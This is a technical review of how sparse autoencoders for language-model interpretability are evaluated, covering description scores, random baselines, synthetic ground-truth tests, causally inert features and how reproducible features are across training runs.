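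A good score shows that the feature's activity follows a pattern that a short phrase can describe, but the phrase may still be wrong in ways that matter. Suppose a feature is active on texts about Paris but is labelled "anything to do with France". In a detection test with 50 active texts and 50 random ones, the label fits all the active texts and perhaps one of the random ones, for a score of 0.99. Only texts about France that do not mention Paris would expose the mistake, and a random sample contains few of them. Low scores are also ambiguous because it is hard to separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the feature, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

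Test items can also contain cues that let a scorer answer correctly without reading the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Because of how the software chose which tokens to mark, active texts had 1.9 marks on average and inactive texts had 3.6. A rule that used only the number of marks in each text and the number given to inactive texts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

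The language models do not seem to have relied much on this shortcut. When Chen made the marks equally informative for both kinds of text, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of a Llama model that had produced many of the original results changed by only 0.001. Chen also ran a simulation test on text windows cut at random positions. One model's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 when it received the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it received shuffled ones. Descriptions therefore carry information about when features are active, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation.

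Comparisons between SAEs are less reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the sampling, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the prompts. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Even a perfect description of a feature's activity may reflect the text more than the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained token embeddings, while others had random ones. In a separate control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token. For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters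 described 100 features and completed the fuzzing test.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control with inconsistent word vectors stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that description scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

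The features themselves were quite different. In the random versions of the largest model, one feature was active on the word "small", another on "tasks", and another on the letters "lat" wherever they occurred. The trained model had a feature that was active on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues computed each feature's entropy over tokens,

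H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. In trained models, the entropy rose with depth. In random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained model had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described.

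Simple algebra suggests why a random network has describable features. Suppose the embeddings x are sparse combinations of underlying features, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the same sparse pattern. Random nonlinear layers may also preserve such patterns or create new ones. Heap and colleagues found some support for both possibilities in small simulations and left open which one matters more.

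The label "active on the word *small*" is therefore correct, and its high score is justified. The random network preserves the word's identity without having learned to do anything with it. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can't show that SAEs on trained models find anything more. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought that the description pipeline partly explained them.

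### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE trains.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector can turn during training, but its cosine similarity with its starting value has to stay at or above 0.8, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
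- With a frozen encoder, the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, while the thresholds and the decoder train.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 entries for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

The comparison used four measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs. The description score is the accuracy of a detection test. Sparse probing finds the dictionary entry whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, and then predicts the concept from that entry alone. Causal editing, from the RAVEL benchmark, swaps the values of some entries between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves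 its answer for the language spoken in Paris as French.

In the main results for layer 12 of Gemma, partly random SAEs scored 0.79 on explained variance, against 0.85 for trained SAEs. The scores were 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The partly random scores come from more than one version of the partly random SAE. The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with about 160 entries active at a time.

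| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one entry | Probing with five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder does well at editing but worse at probing, while the frozen decoder does well at probing but worse at editing. Across all layers and both main SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one entry, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Many of the gaps are small, but Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong.

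Some of these gaps are too small to mean much in a single run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one public SAE for the same layer of Gemma five times with different random seeds. From the spread, he calculated that two single scores must be 0.035 apart to count as different for probing with one entry, and 0.016 apart for descriptions. The 0.03 gap in descriptions exceeds its threshold, but the 0.03 gap in one-entry probing does not.

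An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5 on the causal editing benchmark, which averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a poor result. On the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama failed to train, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485. The similar scores on those layers suggest mainly that the edits hardly worked for any SAE.

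### Why a partly random dictionary can score well

A random dictionary reconstructs activations as well as it does because there are so many entries to choose from. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random unit vector typically overlaps with a given activation by only about 0.02 of the activation's length. But the 160 best of 73,728 random vectors overlap with it by about 0.066 on average. Their sum has a length of 160 × 0.066 ≈ 10.5 along the activation. At right angles to it, the vectors point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √160 ≈ 12.6. With the right scaling, the sum captures

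10.5² / (10.5² + 12.6²) ≈ 41%

of the activation's squared length, even if the activations have no structure at all. Korznikov and colleagues measured 43% for decoder vectors with uniformly random directions. The close agreement is partly luck, since real activations do have structure. The 57% in the table comes from random vectors that they drew to match the overall spread of real activations.

Description and probing scores depend only on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder trains freely, so an entry can come to respond to texts about Paris even if its decoder vector is random. The scores therefore hardly test the random decoder vectors. The version with a frozen encoder is a harder test, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its features having description scores above 0.7. It is not very surprising that some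 did, because the texts that score highest on a random direction often share a word or a topic.

Selection also helps. Sparse probing picks the best of tens of thousands of entries, some of which will track a concept by chance. Causal editing trains a mask to choose which entries to swap, so it can find a useful combination of entries that mean little individually.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any entry starting within the permitted angle of a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but an entry can be useful without reaching that direction. It can keep 0.8 of its random starting vector and add 0.6 of the concept's direction, which gives it an overlap of about 0.6 with the concept, compared with about 0.02 for a random vector. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the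 learned part to about 0.31, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-entry probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the learned part can't fully explain the decoder's performance.

A high score supports the claim that an SAE has found components of the network only if an SAE that had not found them would probably score lower. These experiments make that hard to assume, which weakens much of the published evidence that SAE features are components. They provide much less evidence against the features themselves, because a good dictionary and a poor one can get the same score on an easy test. The trained halves of the partly random SAEs may even have found some real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Their more direct evidence against the SAEs comes from artificial data, where several SAE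 designs missed most of the known features.

### Choosing what to compare against

A network with random weights is only one possible comparison, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose the alternative that fits their claim. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe would have found a pattern in any labelling. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers tests whether the layers contributed anything. Partly trained versions of a model can show when in training a result appears. These checks take fairly little compute, because the significance test is valid for any number of random copies and 20 are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. But a feature can beat every random control even if the network doesn't use it.

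Some measures separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs on CLIP, an image model, with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores for how well features matched human annotations of the images dropped sharply for both controls, while another measure barely changed. For language models, reproducibility may be a better test than description. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could reach high detection scores, but their features did not reappear when SAE training started from a different seed.

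## Tests on data and models where the true features are known

If an SAE finds a "Paris" entry in a language model, researchers can't compare it with the model's true "Paris" direction, or even confirm that the model has one. So they also test SAEs on artificial data, where they choose the true directions themselves. They add a few of these directions together to make each activation, train an SAE on the results, and check how many of the original directions it finds. This should be an easy test, because every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, as SAE training assumes.

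### High explained variance with most features missing

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths that varied around 1. In the simpler version of the data, all features were equally common. In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. The SAEs had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time, which matches the data better than anyone could manage for a real model.

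The tests compared TopK SAEs with three other types. TopK keeps exactly 20 entries active for each input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 active over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains nested groups of entries so that the first few give a rough reconstruction on their own. When the true features had uneven frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The others explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder vector.

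An explained variance of 67% is only slightly higher than random vectors achieve without training. By the calculation in the previous section, the best 20 of 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions capture about 63% of an activation's squared length. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, which is plausible but untested.

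*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger benchmark, gives a milder result. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and makes some of them correlated or hierarchical, so that a "golden retriever" feature, for example, can be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs tested had 4,096 entries, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer entries than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored how well each entry detected its closest true feature using F1, which combines misses and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1. The best SAE reached about 0.88, while supervised probes averaged 0.974, so the SAEs missed some information that a linear classifier with labels could use. This score is also more lenient than a recovery rate, because true features that no entry matches do not lower it.

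One SAE design in the benchmark chooses its entries one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, this design's reconstructions explained more of the variance, but its entries matched the true features less well.

### Why SAEs find frequent features first

The features that SAEs recovered from the uneven data were almost all common ones. One reason is the speed of learning. The gradient of the squared error with respect to a decoder vector dᵢ is

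−2fᵢ(h − ĥ)

which is zero whenever entry i is inactive. If a feature is active in a fraction p of activations, the average gradient for its entry is p times the average when it is active, as Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, point out. Between the most common and the rarest features in the uneven data, p differs by a factor of about 20,000.

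Rare features also contribute little to the loss, however long training lasts. In the uneven data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that misses the rarer half of the features can reconstruct the data almost as well as one that learns them, so it may reduce the loss more by using spare entries for variations of common features.

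Vafaii and colleagues developed a sparse coding model whose updates compensate for rarity. It detected rare features in synthetic data with few misses or false alarms, so slow learning is at least partly fixable. But with ordinary SAEs, failing to find an entry for a rare concept is still weak evidence that the model being studied has no direction for it.

### Entries that match a feature but never respond to it

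Even an entry with the right decoder vector can fail to respond to its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested how often this happens. The test used the small network from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition, which compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Bal's network had 32 features and 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time, and training gave some features more weight than others. The trained network represented 22 features and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 entries on h, including a good one with 4 active entries and a deliberately degraded one with 13.

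For each of the 22 features, Bal found the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then activated each feature alone and ablated the matching entry. Bal calls a match causally inert if the entry is never active in 500 such samples, so ablating it cannot change anything.

The abstract reports that up to 77% of features that pass the recovery test in the degraded SAE are causally inert. That figure is 17 of all 22 best matches, whether or not they passed. The degraded SAE recovered only about 11% of the features in that experiment, and Bal names just one of the 17 inert matches, with a similarity of 0.92, as passing. A later run with stricter control of randomness gives a proper rate:

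| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: inert among all 22 best matches | 2 (9%) | 17 (77%) |
| Second run: features that passed the recovery test | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: inert among those that passed | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

The better-supported estimate is therefore 9% to 17%, based on one training run per SAE. For the other matches in the good SAE, ablating an entry typically changed its own feature's output more than 100 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average.

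Bal distinguishes two causes of inertness. In competitive inertness, an entry points in roughly the right direction, but TopK keeps selecting other entries instead. Bal found this only in the degraded SAE, and it can depend on tiny numerical differences. One feature with a similarity of 0.924 passed the test and was inert on a Windows computer, but not on a Linux one. Structural inertness comes from how the network arranges its features, and it affected even matches with a similarity above 0.999.

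### Two features at opposite ends of one axis

Structural inertness is easiest to see with two features, A and B, that share a single axis u, a vector of length one. The network represents A by adding a multiple of u and B by subtracting one. If their strengths are a and b, then

h = (a − b)u

output for A = ReLU(h·u)

output for B = ReLU(−h·u)

If B is active alone at strength 0.6, then h = −0.6u and the outputs are 0 for A and 0.6 for B, as they should be. The arrangement fails only when both features are active, which happens in 0.25% of cases if each is independently active 5% of the time.

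Suppose an SAE has an entry with u as both its encoder and decoder vector, so its activation is f = ReLU(h·u). Its cosine similarity with B's direction is −1, which counts as a perfect match if we ignore the sign. But when B is active at 0.6, f = ReLU(−0.6) = 0, so ablating the entry changes nothing.

Steering with the same decoder vector works. If neither feature is active, subtracting u from h raises B's output from 0 to 1 and leaves A's at 0. Ablating the direction instead of the SAE entry changes the score on u from −0.6 to 0 and removes B completely. So a network can use an SAE entry's direction even when ablating the entry fails.

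Bal calls the entry read-inert for B, because it is not active when B is present. An entry is write-inert if steering with it does not affect the feature's output. In the good SAE, one entry matched two features at opposite ends of an axis. Ablating it had a strong, specific effect on one feature and none on the other, but steering with a negative sign changed the second feature's output 310 times as much as the average change in the others. Bal found five such cases, involving three distinct pairs of features, because two pairs appear in both SAEs. Conversely, in the earlier example with two coordinates, an entry that tracked h₂ would detect the concept well but would be write-inert, because later layers ignore h₂.

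The good SAE has probably not lost the two inert features, though Bal may be right that better training cannot remove the structural inertness of their matches. If the SAE left both features out of its reconstructions, its average error would rise by about 2 × 0.05 × ⅓ ≈ 0.033, assuming their directions have length one. Its total error in Bal's earlier runs was only about 0.011. Other entries must therefore be reconstructing these features, and a comparison that kept the sign might have found those entries.

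Opposite concepts raise a similar problem in language models, since standard SAE entries cannot be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this constraint splits a single axis, such as male to female, into two entries or loses one end of it. Their SAE allows negative values, and one of its entries was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

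### How far the toy results carry over

One synthetic counterexample is enough to refute the idea that good reconstruction guarantees recovery of the true features. The recovery rates are much less likely to carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because their synthetic features are independent of one another and real features are not. But their synthetic features are also unusually crowded, which could make them harder to recover. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical direction's nearest neighbour has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.35. The same ratio of features to dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would give about 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that even a billion features in a model of that size would give only about 0.15. An SAE might therefore recover more than 7% to 9%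 of a language model's features, if the model has features of this kind at all.

Rankings of SAE designs have not carried over reliably either. TopK was far ahead on the synthetic data, but on Gemma, partly random versions of it remained competitive with the trained one. Matryoshka did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, as it often does on language models, but had the lowest recovery when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with other settings. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), allowing negative values reduced reconstruction error by 30% to 40% on synthetic data but increased it on a small language model and an image model. Zhu and colleagues had found that the same change improved results on language models, so differences in training may matter as much as the design.

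Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, estimating directions for 83 concepts from example sentences. Only 7 concepts passed, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the 7 matches was inert. This shows the problem can occur in a language model, but 7 matches are too few to estimate how often.

### Trained and compiled networks with known structure

Some researchers build the known structure into a network instead of making up activations. The Tracr compiler, for example, turns a readable program into transformer weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), an SAE-based method perfectly separated the attention components that four such programs used from the unused ones. This is encouraging, but finding which components matter is easier than recovering the directions inside them.

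Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one SAE entry was active when the sequence needed exactly one more expression to be complete. If the model used this entry to count, clamping it should have changed how many expressions the model wrote. In the four examples they report, the model wrote the correct number (between 1 and 8) whether they clamped the entry to zero or to its largest value in either direction. Clamping an "adjective" entry in a model of simple English also had no visible effect. Both entries track a real property of the grammar, but these tests show no sign that the models depend on either entry alone. The arithmetic model may still keep count in some other way, since we can know the grammar without knowing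 how the network implements it.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model with a known set of internal parts on children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active at a time, so its output is always a sum of 8 known vectors. Most of these neurons have a clear meaning, and the model uses them. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability of "eat", and removing them cut that probability to a fifth.

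They trained an SAE on the output of one of these blocks, with the correct number of entries and the correct number active. It reconstructed the output with an error of only about 4%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's vector and the closest decoder vector was 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random vectors. A transcoder, which is similar but predicts the block's output from its input, reached 0.709. The transcoder has to reproduce what the block does, while the SAE only has to compress the output. The transcoder also scored higher across several designs and levels of sparsity. An SAE can therefore miss most of the real components even when they have exactly the form it assumes. It is unclear how common this is in ordinary language models, because their MLP blocks are not built to be sparse and their true components are unknown.

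## Whether the same features return when the analysis is repeated

Researchers can train a second SAE on the same model and check whether it finds the same features as the first, even when the model's true features are unknown. A "Paris" feature that is a distinct part of the model should appear in both SAEs, but one that results from just one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations may not.

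### How researchers match features from two SAEs

The entries in a dictionary have no natural order, so entry 500 in one SAE has no particular connection to entry 500 in another. Researchers therefore pair entries by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, and usually count two entries as the same feature if the similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but it is far above the similarity of two random vectors in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, which is typically about 0.04.

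The simplest rule gives each feature its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, so several features can have the same match. One-to-one matching instead finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7. They found that nearest-neighbour matching gives almost the same results. Other choices may matter more. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the similarity and leaves out entries whose encoder and decoder vectors barely align. Ignoring the sign can only raise the sharing rate, and leaving out those entries probably raises it too.

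### Two SAEs on Llama shared 30% of their features

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two with 32,000 entries, trained on Pythia-160m, shared 42%. As they compared more SAEs, the share of features with a match in at least one other SAE rose only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

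Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a detection test. The closest feature in the second SAE had a similarity of about 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast. A good description doesn't guarantee that a feature will return, although features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average.

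The sharing rate also depends on how researchers build and train the SAE. It fell as Paulo and Belrose added dictionary entries or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs did. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that another group found the opposite, possibly because the studies had different numbers of entries that never became active.

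SAEs need much less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features had a close match in the reference. That share rose to 17% after 25 million tokens and 29% after 50 million.

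Even these low rates may overstate how consistently SAEs learn the same features. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With at least 16,384 positions available, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random values, so some of the agreement may come from those shared starting values.

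Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs converge on the same features as their training data grows. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is the point in dispute.

### Larger dictionaries split and absorb features

The features also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Splitting is a mild problem for the view that features are stable causal components, because the narrower features together still cover the broad one.

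Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether an SAE of any size gives the right features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its features don't break down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they added individual entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new entry carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the new entry adds it a second time. When they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 entries on GPT-2 small, 657 of the larger SAE's entries had no close match in the smaller one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

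This result is compatible with the component reading, since 768 entries may be too few for all the components. The test of atomicity challenges that reading more. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large SAE. The meta-SAE broke an "Albert Einstein" feature down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

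However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the parts leave out a good deal of each feature. A direction can also be a sum of other directions without the network treating it as a sum. For example, later layers might read the "Einstein" direction directly. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

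Absorption is a less obvious failure than splitting. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", so that the activation for "short" contains both. As in the earlier example of coloured shapes, using one entry for the combination has a lower sparsity penalty than using two. The "short" entry therefore also takes on the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" entry stays off for "short", although it is active for most other words that start with S.

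Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One entry detected words starting with S quite well but missed "short", for which a separate "short" entry was active instead. The "short" entry's decoder vector had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main entry's, but the entry was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating this entry had by far the largest effect of any entry. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from it, ablating the entry no longer had a significant effect.

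Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Matching features by their decoder vectors can miss it. In a simulation with known features, the broad feature's decoder vector was exactly right, and absorption appeared only in its encoder. Two SAEs could therefore seem to share a "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on different words in each.

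### Most features return almost always or rarely

A comparison of two SAEs can't show whether a missing feature is rare in general or was just unlucky in that run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Each had 16,384 entries, 64 of them active at a time, and only the starting values differed. For each feature i in one SAE, they counted the other SAEs that contained a match, Xᵢ, and estimated the probability that it reappears as

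pᵢ = Xᵢ/95

The average was about 0.75, meaning a randomly chosen feature had about a 75% chance of having a match in another run. This makes it comparable to Paulo and Belrose's sharing rates of 30% and 42%. It is much higher, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder vectors.

The average combines two distinct groups. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Relatively few were near the middle. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

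Unstable features typically had descriptions such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy.

To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens rather than 0.44%, and tend to be weaker, so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. So in this setting, the features that reliably return contain most of the information GPT-2 needs for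 its predictions.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE | Active entries | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |

ReLU SAEs usually reconstruct activations less well, but this doesn't seem to fully account for their stability. The ReLU SAE in the table is also more stable than the TopK SAE with nearly the same explained variance, although it needs almost three times as many active entries.

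### Different axes for the same space

An unstable feature may be missing from another SAE because the second SAE has described the same part of activation space with different vectors. Three dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose that one SAE uses the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as its decoder vectors and another uses

a = (2, 2, −1)/3

b = (2, −1, 2)/3

c = (−1, 2, 2)/3

These vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. For example, a·b = (4 − 2 − 2)/9 = 0. They span the same space as the axes, since (1, 0, 0) = (2a + 2b − c)/3 and similar sums give the other two. But the highest similarity between any of them and any axis is 2/3, or about 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs share no features.

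Sparsity can sometimes determine which of the two sets an SAE learns. Both sets need three active entries at strength 1 to reconstruct (1, 1, 1). To reconstruct (1, 0, 0), the axes need only one entry, while the rotated set needs three, including an extra entry for −c because a standard SAE cannot give c a negative strength. Sparsity therefore favors the axes if the model often uses one axis at a time. If the model usually uses several together, or if the features are so rare that they hardly affect the loss, the set the SAE learns may depend on its starting values.

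The choice of set matters when editing the model. Ablating all three directions has the same effect whichever set one uses, but ablating only a turns (1, 0, 0) into (5/9, −4/9, 2/9), which leaves more than half of the first coordinate and changes the other two. Zaghw and colleagues therefore treat the whole block of coordinates as the stable unit of intervention.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features random directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones less well.

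The evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. The unstable features' decoder vectors occupied the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of this space in one SAE also accounted for most of the unstable features in others, but spaces this large overlap considerably by chance. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors did about as well on another SAE. Unstable features therefore seem to come from a particular region of activation space, even though their exact directions vary. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains all unstable features.

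If a concept needs several dimensions, we should expect some variation of this kind. In GPT-2, for instance, researchers have found that the days of the week form a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can capture such a shape. A small group of entries can span the whole space that contains it, or many entries can each cover a small part of the shape. In both cases, Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of entries instead of single directions.

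Matching can also overstate agreement on such a shape. Suppose one SAE places seven entries around a circle, one for each day, and a second places its seven halfway between the days. Each entry is then within 26 degrees of one in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.90. All seven would count as shared, although the first SAE has an entry for "Monday" and the second has one for "between Monday and Tuesday".

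### When the most important features are the least reproducible

In the masking test, the features that mattered most tended to return. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite for the most important features of all. They ranked each SAE's features by how much setting each one to zero in the reconstruction raised the model's loss. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

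The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear in many language models in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first token. They help to control attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Because these values are so large, the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance in this layer of GPT-2 and 99.9% in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B.

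A TopK SAE can reconstruct a single direction in many ways. Let v be the first principal component and u any direction at right angles to it, and suppose that two entries point 60 degrees to either side of v:

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

An SAE might represent a unit direction v with two entries, d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u, where u is a unit direction perpendicular to v. The entries sum to v because the parts along u cancel, so the SAE can reconstruct an activation of 10v by giving each entry a coefficient of 10. Removing d₁ then leaves 5v − 8.7u, which has a large component along u that the original activation lacked. Another run can reconstruct the same activation using a different direction u′, perpendicular to both u and v, and its entries will have a similarity of only 0.25 with the first pair.

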